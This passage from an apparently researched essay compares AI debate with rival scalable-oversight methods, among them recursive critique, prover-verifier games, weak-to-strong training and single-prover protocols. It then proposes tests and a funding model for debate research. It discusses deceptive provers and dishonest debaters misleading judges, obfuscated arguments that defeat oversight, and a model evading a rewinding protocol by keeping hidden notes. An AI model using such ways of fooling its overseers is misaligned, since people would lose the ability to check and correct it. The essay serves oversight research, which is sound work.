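| Mathematics | 66.3 | 85.9 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 93.8 |
| English reading | 49.1 | 57.0 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 67.2 |

Voting explains much of the improvement in mathematics and less of it in English. The remaining gains of eight and ten points come to about five and seven questions, respectively.

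The same people then assessed a model that outperformed them on a harder English test. Alone they scored 34.4%, and the model's first answers scored 65.6%. After reading the model's answers and two levels of its critiques, they scored 71.9%, while the critiques themselves scored 68.0%. That lead is two or three questions, and with only one level of critiques, they had scored slightly lower than the model.

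Models from 2024 were poor at recursive critique. On difficult questions, Qwen2.5-14B was right 98.4% of the time after reading two correct answers, 55.5% after one correct and one wrong, and 1.1% after two wrong ones. It mostly endorsed what it had read. Debate has the same weakness when both debaters are wrong, and recursive critique doesn't yet overcome it.

### Training answers that are easy to check

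Prover-verifier games, which Recchia and colleagues list among the alternatives to debate, try to make the answer itself easier to check instead of adding a critic. In Kirchner and colleagues' 2024 version, a small verifier learns from known answers to predict whether a solution is correct. An honest prover earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a second prover earns reward for wrong solutions that convince it. The researchers then retrain the verifier on solutions from both provers and repeat the cycle. Over time, the honest prover should learn to write solutions that a weak reader can follow.

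The deceptive prover corresponds to the dishonest debater, but the two provers never answer each other. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also points out that the game rewards legible reasoning, whereas debate aims at true conclusions. More importantly, the game needs the right answers throughout, both to train the verifier and to check whether each prover has succeeded, while debate can in principle do without them. Clear writing also offers no protection if the judge never learns from its mistakes. When Kenton's team had a model write short, numbered steps for a fixed judge, with no critic, the model did worse than the ordinary baseline.

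A stricter version of the idea has the model supply a formal proof. Chen and colleagues describe "self-proving models", which learn to give an answer and then prove its correctness to a checking procedure. A wrong answer will almost always fail the check, however capable the model is, so there is no judge for the model to manipulate. The method covers only problems that already have such a procedure, and most tasks people would want debate for do not.

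### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Weak-to-strong generalisation makes no attempt to improve the judge. A weak model labels a set of examples, making some mistakes, and a strong model trains on the labels. The hypothesis, as *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) states it, is that the strong model will end up performing better than its supervisor. The hope is that it already understands the task from its earlier training, so that the labels only have to show it which task to do. Researchers measure success by the performance gap recovered,

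PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak),

where the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on true labels. The 45% that Kenton's team reported for debate is a similar fraction, measured from the judge-only training run instead of the judge's own score.

The main danger is that the strong model also learns its supervisor's mistakes. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh et al., 2025) finds in a theoretical analysis that a strong model with plenty of data corrects wrong labels early in training but can get worse if training continues. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports that improving both the labels and the questions recovered up to 100% of the gap for some models on mathematics problems.

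Weak-to-strong training can explain part of debate's best result. In the Google DeepMind experiment, the model overtook its judge even when it trained on the judge's verdicts alone, without a critic. Weak-to-strong training also has an advantage over debate. The supervisor usually labels a fixed set of examples before the student starts training, so the student can't search for answers that fool the supervisor. But the student learns only from those examples, and nobody judges its new work.

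Debate and weak-to-strong generalization can also be combined. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024), two models argued for and against an answer before a weak model labelled it. Lang, Huang and Li (2025) ran the fullest test in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Two copies of a 14-billion-parameter model debated each question, and a seven-billion-parameter model learned to label answers using the transcript. The researchers then trained the larger model on those labels. In the most successful version, four small models each learned from a different debate, and the researchers averaged their labels.

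| Accuracy (%) | Weak supervisor | Ordinary weak-to-strong | With one debate | With four debates | Training on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 90.0 | 91.5 | 91.7 | 92.6 | 93.4 |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | 86.0 | 88.0 | 88.2 | 88.7 | 89.9 |
| Commonsense reading questions | 87.5 | 88.2 | 88.4 | 88.8 | 89.8 |
| Human preferences between replies | 48.8 | 49.5 | 49.5 | 50.2 | 50.8 |

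On the science questions, ordinary weak-to-strong training recovered 44.1% of the gap and the version with four debates recovered 76.5%. These percentages make small differences look large. One debate added at most 0.2 points, and most of the improvement came from averaging over four debates. The paper lacks the natural control, an average of four supervisors without debates. In the last row, the recovered gap is 70%, yet every method, including training on true labels, did about as well as a coin toss.

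Lang and colleagues also tried informing the weak model through consultancy and through market-making, in which a single model argues against whichever answer the supervisor currently favours. The version with four debates beat both methods on every task, by 0.5 to 1.1 points. The version with one debate led the better of the two by 0 to 0.4 points. Going beyond three turns made the results worse, which the researchers attributed to the models' inability to handle long transcripts.

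### Checking the parts separately

Another approach is to split a task into pieces small enough to check, then combine the results. For example, a developer might have a model summarise each chapter of a book, have people check those summaries against the chapters, and then combine them into a summary of the whole book. Iterated amplification uses this approach to train models.

Debate also splits questions up, but it follows only one branch. If each claim is split into ten parts at each of three levels, full decomposition leaves 1,000 pieces to check, while a debate leads to one. Wen and colleagues describe this as the difference between breadth-first and depth-first search. Checking every piece takes more work, but it exposes a flaw even if no debater chooses to point it out. It doesn't help when the flaw isn't visible in any single piece, which is why obfuscated arguments defeat both decomposition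 and debate.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* applies a related idea to a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. The model may argue at any length, but only passed checks count towards acceptance, and each check has a limited chance of passing a false claim. If that chance is 10% and the checks are independent, a false claim has a one in a thousand chance of passing three of them. This removes consultancy's main fault, which is that it rewards eloquence, but somebody has to devise checks whose failure rates are known.

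### One benchmark for several protocols

Judge accuracy is a poor way of comparing methods as different as these, because blind trust in a truthful model would score well. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, measure instead how much better a model does by arguing for the truth. They run each protocol twice, once with the model defending the true answer and once with it defending a false one, and compare its scores. In the version behind their main results, the score difference is

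2 × (*p*ₜ − *p*ₓ),

where *p*ₜ is the probability the judge gives to the true answer when the model defends it, and *p*ₓ is the probability the judge gives to the false answer when the model defends that. Halving their published scores gives the advantage of honesty in percentage points.

| Protocol | Advantage of honesty |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 62 points |
| One argument, no questions from the judge | 61 points |
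| Consultancy, four versions | 14 to 18 points |
| Debate, four versions | 68 to 71 points |

The test used 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and stronger models, some with a calculator, as the debaters. Debate did best, but it beat the judge alone by only seven to nine points. Its lead over consultancy, in which the judge questioned a lone adviser, was far larger because the questioning made the judge much easier to mislead. Studies that compare debate only with consultancy may therefore make debate look far better than it is.

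Neither the number of turns nor the order of speaking made a significant difference. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suspect that the problems were too easy for extra turns to matter, and they call the experiment small and demonstrative. They did not test weak-to-strong training, decomposition or the use of a single critique, so the benchmark has yet to compare debate with its most serious rivals.

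### Protocols with one prover

Theorists have questioned whether debate needs two debaters. Chen and colleagues object that its guarantees depend on two equally able models, one of which is truthful. A defender can reply that training should produce honesty because honesty is the winning strategy. But one debater has to argue honestly when the other lies, and neither will if both copies of a model prefer to deceive the judge.

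Their own protocols use a single prover. Suppose a computation combines people's answers to many questions by fixed rules. The prover commits to an answer for every question and proves mathematically that the final result follows from them. The judge then puts a few randomly chosen questions to real people. This works if the computation is robust, meaning that the result stays the same when at most a fraction ε of the answers are wrong. A prover with a false result must therefore have falsified more than a fraction ε of the answers. If ε is 1%, about 460 random checks will catch a false result 99% of the time, whether there are a hundred thousand questions or ten million.

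Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. As Chen and colleagues explain, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no single-prover protocol can efficiently check every computation that consults a black box. If the result depends on every answer from the black box being right, the judge has to check them all.

Chen and colleagues argue that computations based on human judgement ought to be robust anyway, since people make mistakes, and that taking a majority vote of several people could make them robust. Repetition helps against careless errors but doesn't make a fragile argument easy to check. Suppose an argument has 100 essential steps and 101 people assess each one. A liar has to falsify only 51 of the 10,100 answers, so the judge needs about 900 random checks to catch the lie 99% of the time, whereas asking one person about each step would take only 100 questions.

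*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the judge's work by relying on developers' ability to save and restore a model's state. The judge asks a question, restores the model to its state before the question, and asks another. The model has no memory of the other questions, so it cannot adjust its answers to fit them. Cross-examination in debate uses fresh copies of a debater for much the same purpose. The guarantee fails if the model can keep notes anywhere that the judge does not also restore.

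Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on a digit-reading judge like the one in the original debate experiment. The computation determined whether most of up to 67 million random six-pixel selections from an image looked to this judge like a particular digit. Checking the result took about 80 of the judge's judgements, with a chance of error below one in a trillion, while the prover did about 60 times as much work as the plain computation. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the judge could have estimated the majority from about 80 random selections without any prover. They had also picked images for which the computation was robust. The experiment shows that the protocol can be run, but not that a supervisor would benefit from using it.

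*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) studies how to check an answer without revealing the confidential data behind it. It also shows that in doubly-efficient debate, where an honest critic needs only a moderate amount of computing time, a judge with that much time could run the honest critic's program itself. This would replace the second debater and turn the debate into an argument with one prover. However, the judge would need a program it already trusts, and debate is meant for judges who have neither such a program nor the time to run it.

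Chiesa and colleagues also offer a method that needs neither an honest opponent nor a robust computation. Whoever supplies a judgement adds a digital signature that nobody can forge, and the prover shows that every answer it relied on is signed. The judge then has little work to do, even when the argument is fragile. But the method doesn't save much human labour overall, because the people who sign must still answer every question that arises in the computation. In debate, the models predict those answers and a person settles only the disputed one.

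| Protocol | What it assumes | Can it check an argument that one flaw would ruin? |
|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate | An honest critic, and an argument short enough to write out | Yes |
| Stability protocol of Li and colleagues | An honest critic and a stable argument | Not cheaply |
| Single prover (Chen and colleagues) | A robust computation | Not cheaply |
| Single prover with rewinding | A robust computation, and no memory outside the saved state | Not cheaply |
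| Signed judgements | A trusted person or device that signs every answer | Yes |

For arguments with plenty of independent support, the second debater has become much less important. In the earlier three-round example, where each claim rests on 66 of 99 subclaims, a liar has to falsify at least 17³ = 4,913 of the 970,299 final judgements, so random checking would need about 900 human answers. The stability protocol needs about 290, and a simple program could often play its critic. Debate keeps a clear theoretical advantage on fragile arguments that the models can write out in full, where a capable critic can find the one bad step that a random check would probably miss.

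### Whether any rival does better

By Lakatos's test, none of these methods has superseded debate. With untrained models, a single critique achieves most of debate's gains using less computation, so it should replace longer debates where developers only want better verdicts. It hasn't matched debate's training result, and the thin evidence from Kenton's runs with untrained critics suggests that it wouldn't. Research on weak-to-strong training explains how a student can outperform its supervisor, but not why accuracy held steady with a critic and fell without one. The single-prover protocols would work even when no model will expose another's lies, a case where debate fails, but so far only proofs and one experiment with digits support them.

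The rivals also share debate's largest gap in evidence, which is on tasks without checkable answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* treats the extension to such tasks as a hypothesis. The weak-to-strong studies need true labels to calculate how much of the performance gap between weak and strong models they have closed, and prover-verifier games need true labels for training. The single-prover protocols need a program that specifies in advance which questions to ask people and how to combine the answers, and nobody has such a program for judging whether a research plan is good.

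Weak-to-strong training depends least on people being able to follow the answer, which may make it the most attractive option for tasks where they can't. It is also the hardest method to check on those tasks. The model may learn to give true answers, or it may learn to give answers its supervisors would believe. Both kinds of model give the same answers wherever the supervisors are right, and where the supervisors are wrong, they cannot tell which kind they have trained.

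## What evidence should lead researchers to expand or abandon debate

No rival approach has replaced debate, but researchers can't infer from that how much to spend on it. Most of the organisations involved also work on other approaches.

### Who is working on debate now

In 2026 Irving left his post as chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute for a new nonprofit, Resolution, which launched under the name Sequent. Its founders also include Pfau, Alex Holness-Tofts from the institute's alignment team, and researchers from Timaeus, a group that works on AI safety using a mathematical theory of how neural networks learn. Resolution has announced a $160 million grant from the funder Coefficient Giving, of which $52 million depends on how hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs.

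Resolution's launch post doesn't set aside a share for debate. It lists scalable oversight as one of several research areas, including learning theory and game theory, and doesn't consider any single approach highly likely to succeed. Resolution also says debate is useless if practical training cannot reach the equilibria that make it safe. One reason for combining these fields in one organisation is that learning theorists might find out whether training can reach those equilibria.

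The institute was more committed to safety cases than to debate. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk from his time there, Pfau explained that another oversight method could replace debate in the team's safety case. He also credited Brown-Cohen at Google DeepMind with leading the work on a protocol for obfuscated arguments. That work and the 2026 mathematics experiment give Google DeepMind the strongest recent record on debate of any AI company.

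Anthropic's position is less clear. Bowman described debate between AI systems, moderated by a person, as the main agenda his group was pursuing in this area, but that agenda dates from 2023. In a June 2026 interview with Reed for 80,000 Hours, Irving said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all seem to rely on some mixture of character training, scalable oversight and close monitoring. Character training is meant to give a model good values or rules that will still guide it as it becomes more capable. Scalable oversight need not involve debate.

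Arcadia Alignment has the most specific plans. It began with checkable tasks because it thinks a method that fails on those will almost certainly fail on vaguer ones. Next, it wants to test harder-to-verify tasks and protocols that reward debaters for splitting a problem into simpler claims. It will consider the work a success if it can say confidently when debate training is necessary, which protocol suits which subject, and how results differ between checkable and vaguer tasks.

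None of the larger organisations appears to treat debate as its main plan. In Laudan's terms, they are pursuing debate without accepting it.

### Yudkowsky, Irving and Christiano

In August 2026 Irving debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known pessimist about AI, for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), they began by taking turns to state beliefs they expected the other to reject. Yudkowsky first said that current human institutions, or anything close to them, cannot achieve superalignment, meaning the alignment of AI far more capable than people. Irving strongly disagreed. They then discussed how Resolution's work might help, followed by scalable oversight in depth.

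Yudkowsky and Irving disagree less about the quality of today's methods than this opening suggests. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, predicts human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, and calls for an aggressive policy response. Irving had already granted much of this in his 80,000 Hours interview. He said that nobody has a strong argument that the companies' plans will work, and that the right time to slow down was "now", or some time ago. Irving, who helped design prover-estimator debate, also said of obfuscated arguments, "We don't have a good solution to this problem." He thinks the problem could also affect methods in which a model criticises its own work.

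Irving's main worry is that evidence from today's models will stop applying once models surpass people. He gave an example from DeepMind's Sparrow project in about 2022. The team had trained a chatbot that was fairly good at avoiding racist answers to factual questions, but after they trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems.

Irving's other example is closer to debate. A Go program that trains against an opponent of fixed strength learns to exploit that opponent, then loses badly to a strong one. Irving, a good amateur player, has noticed his own game getting worse after many games against weak opponents. In most debate training the judge is also fixed, and researchers hope that an improving critic will keep the proposer from picking up similar bad habits.

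Irving's answer is to study superintelligent systems indirectly, through mathematical models and small experiments designed to reproduce a particular obstacle. He and Yudkowsky disagree about whether such research can succeed in time. If Yudkowsky is right, even excellent results for debate would justify using it only on systems about as capable as today's, and nobody should rely on those results to build superintelligence.

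Irving and Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, co-wrote "AI safety via debate" and have disagreed about generalisation for years. Irving recalls sketching the question on blackboards with Amodei in 2018 or 2019. Amodei expected a model trained on plenty of good behaviour to keep behaving well as it grew more capable, and Irving was less confident that it would.

Christiano, the third author, now heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. Speaking as a private citizen in November 2026, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development does not slow. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's view that better graders and fixes for reward hacking should help for the next few generations of models, but that no single approach has better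 than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will work out the rest.

This judgement applies to every current approach, not just debate. Debate is one way to build a better grader, so on Christiano's view it could be useful for a while without being the final answer. Low odds for each method are also a reason to fund several. If five methods each had a 30% chance of working and failed independently, the chance that at least one would work would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. But obfuscated arguments could defeat several of them at once, so the real figure would be lower.

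### What short forecasts change

In Irving's most likely scenario, superintelligence arrives in two to three years, though he thinks it could take ten. Patel (2026) reports a similar spread in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

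Debate has progressed slowly, taking eight years to get from the proposal to training runs that measured whether the proposer's answers improved. At that pace, evidence on tasks without checkable answers would arrive too late if Irving's forecast is right, but early enough if Erdil's is. Such forecasts give researchers a reason to choose a deadline, even if they differ on the date, which partly answers Feyerabend's objection that any deadline for a struggling programme would be arbitrary.

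Short forecasts also make a working version of debate more valuable. If AI systems are to do much of the remaining alignment research, people will need a way to tell good research from bad. Resolution, which plans to automate much of its own work, says the key is distinguishing real progress from apparent progress, and warns that some mistakes will be very hard to catch. Buhl and colleagues intended debate for supervising an automated researcher. But debate has so far shown little benefit in detecting flawed research, so the urgency justifies testing it on research soon, but not relying on it.

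Irving expects theory to be easier to automate than experiments because a computer can check a proof. But debate already has more theorems than tests of them. Researchers still need to measure, among other things, how often people misjudge small claims and how stable real arguments are. These measurements take experts' time, and automation helps much less with that. New funding would do more good paying for them than for another protocol.

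### Five tests

The experiments below would help researchers decide whether to spend more or less on debate. The thresholds are proposals. Researchers may prefer other numbers, but they should publish them before seeing any results.

| Test | Compare debate with | Expand if | Cut back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks without checkable answers | The same training without a critic | Debate leads by at least 7 points | Debate leads by less than 3 points |
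| Much weaker judges | The same judges without a critic | The lead holds as the ability gap grows from 10 to 30 points | The lead falls by more than half |
| No word limit | Debates limited to 150 words | The proposer's accuracy stays within 2 points | It falls by 5 points or more under every alternative rule |
| Stability of real questions | Random checks of the written-out argument | At least half have a ρ of 4 or less | Fewer than a fifth do, and critics miss most planted flaws |
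| Equal resources | A single critique, averaged verdicts and weak-to-strong training | Debate is the most accurate, or ties at no more than twice the cost | A rival does as well at a tenth of the cost |

To test debate on tasks without checkable answers, a team could train models to predict whether recent scientific findings will hold up, then have experts repeat or re-examine the studies. Neither the judge nor the debaters would have the answers during training. With 400 answers from each method, the margin of error on the difference would be about 7 points. A lead of 7 points would therefore be hard to attribute to chance, and a lead below 3 would rule out a 10-point advantage.

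Debate led by 2 points in mathematics, and confirming a lead that small would take nearly 10,000 answers from each method. The team should therefore compare accuracy late in training, when the mathematics runs differed most, at a stopping point chosen in advance. It should also train a version without a critic at the lower learning rate that debate used.

In the Google DeepMind experiment, debate training took the model only about eight points above the score its judge could reach alone. A harder test would use much weaker judges, pairing one judge with several debaters of increasing ability and one debater with several judges. Both comparisons are necessary because Wang found that a judge's own quality may matter more than the gap in ability between judge and debater. Researchers should also say beforehand which judges they expect to be too weak. If debate's lead shrinks as the gap grows,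 debate may still be useful when judge and debater are nearly equal, but the central hope of 2018, that weak judges could supervise much stronger debaters, will have failed.

Researchers could test debate without the 150-word limit, since a real dispute about research may need far more. Irving points out that people can argue for hours and make hundreds of points, while current models lose accuracy after a few exchanges. Removing the limit alone would probably repeat the earlier collapse. A better experiment would replace it with a rule from the original plan, such as requiring the critic to name one faulty step and then discuss only that step. Researchers should also track how often the critic wins, because if the proposer is wrong 25% of the time and the critic wins 60% of debates, the judge must be rejecting many correct answers.

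Experts could measure how stable real questions are by taking 200 claims from published research, listing the evidence for each, and working out how many pieces would have to fail together to overturn it. For a claim that rests on 12 pieces of evidence, ρ is 12/4 = 3 if any four failures would overturn it, and 12 if any single failure would. If the argument has three such levels, with 12³ = 1,728 claims at the bottom, the protocol of Li and colleagues needs about 120 debates for a 99% chance of catching a lie when ρ is 3, and about 8,000 when ρ is 12.

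Stability alone wouldn't be a reason to prefer debate, because when ρ is 3, about 120 random checks of the written-out argument would also catch the lie. Debate has an advantage when a stable argument is too long to write out, or when a fragile one has a flaw that a critic can find. The experts should therefore also plant flaws in the fragile arguments and record how often critics find them.

The sample has to be this large because a smaller one might miss obfuscated arguments altogether. If these affect 5% of questions, a set of 28, like Arcadia Alignment's, has a 24% chance of containing none. A set of 200 would contain about ten.

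Comparisons should give every method the same computing budget and the same number of hours of human judgement, and should include debate with a critic that does not train. Speed matters as well as accuracy. Irving thinks that developers might use a safer method that was two to ten times slower if governments arranged a temporary pause, but that this would be hard in a race. If debate is that much slower, it is worth keeping ready for a pause, though companies are unlikely to adopt it before then.

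### From a result to a funding share

Suppose a funder has $10 million a year for debate and three rivals, and gives each a 20% chance of working on tasks without checkable answers. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Suppose also that each doubling of the money spent on a method that works adds the same benefit. The best split then gives each method a share in proportion to its chance of working:

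share of method *i* = *p*ᵢ / (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + *p*₄).

With equal chances, debate gets 25%, or $2.5 million.

The funder then pays for the test on tasks without checkable answers. It expects a favourable result 60% of the time if debate works and 15% of the time if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, a favourable result raises the chance that debate works to

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.15) = 0.5.

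| Result | Chance that debate works | Debate's share | Annual funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 20% | 25% | $2.5 million |
| Favourable | 50% | 45% | $4.5 million |
| Unfavourable | 11% | 15% | $1.5 million |
| Unfavourable twice | 5% | 8% | $0.8 million |

The last row assumes a second, independent test of the same quality. The formula never reduces a share to zero, but a share can become too small to fund useful research. If $0.8 million cannot pay for another serious test, the funder should stop funding debate and give the money to the rivals.

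Deadlines change the shares only if some methods take longer than others. Suppose the work on debate has a 50% chance of being finished before anyone needs it, and each rival has an 80% chance. Multiplying each method's chance of working by its chance of being ready cuts debate's starting share to 17%, and a favourable result then raises it to 34% instead of 45%.

The quality of the test matters just as much. If debate would pass an easier test 60% of the time when it works and 40% of the time when it doesn't, passing only raises the chance that it works from 20% to 27%, and its share from 25% to 31%. Beating a consultant who has to argue for the wrong answer half the time is probably one of these easier tests.
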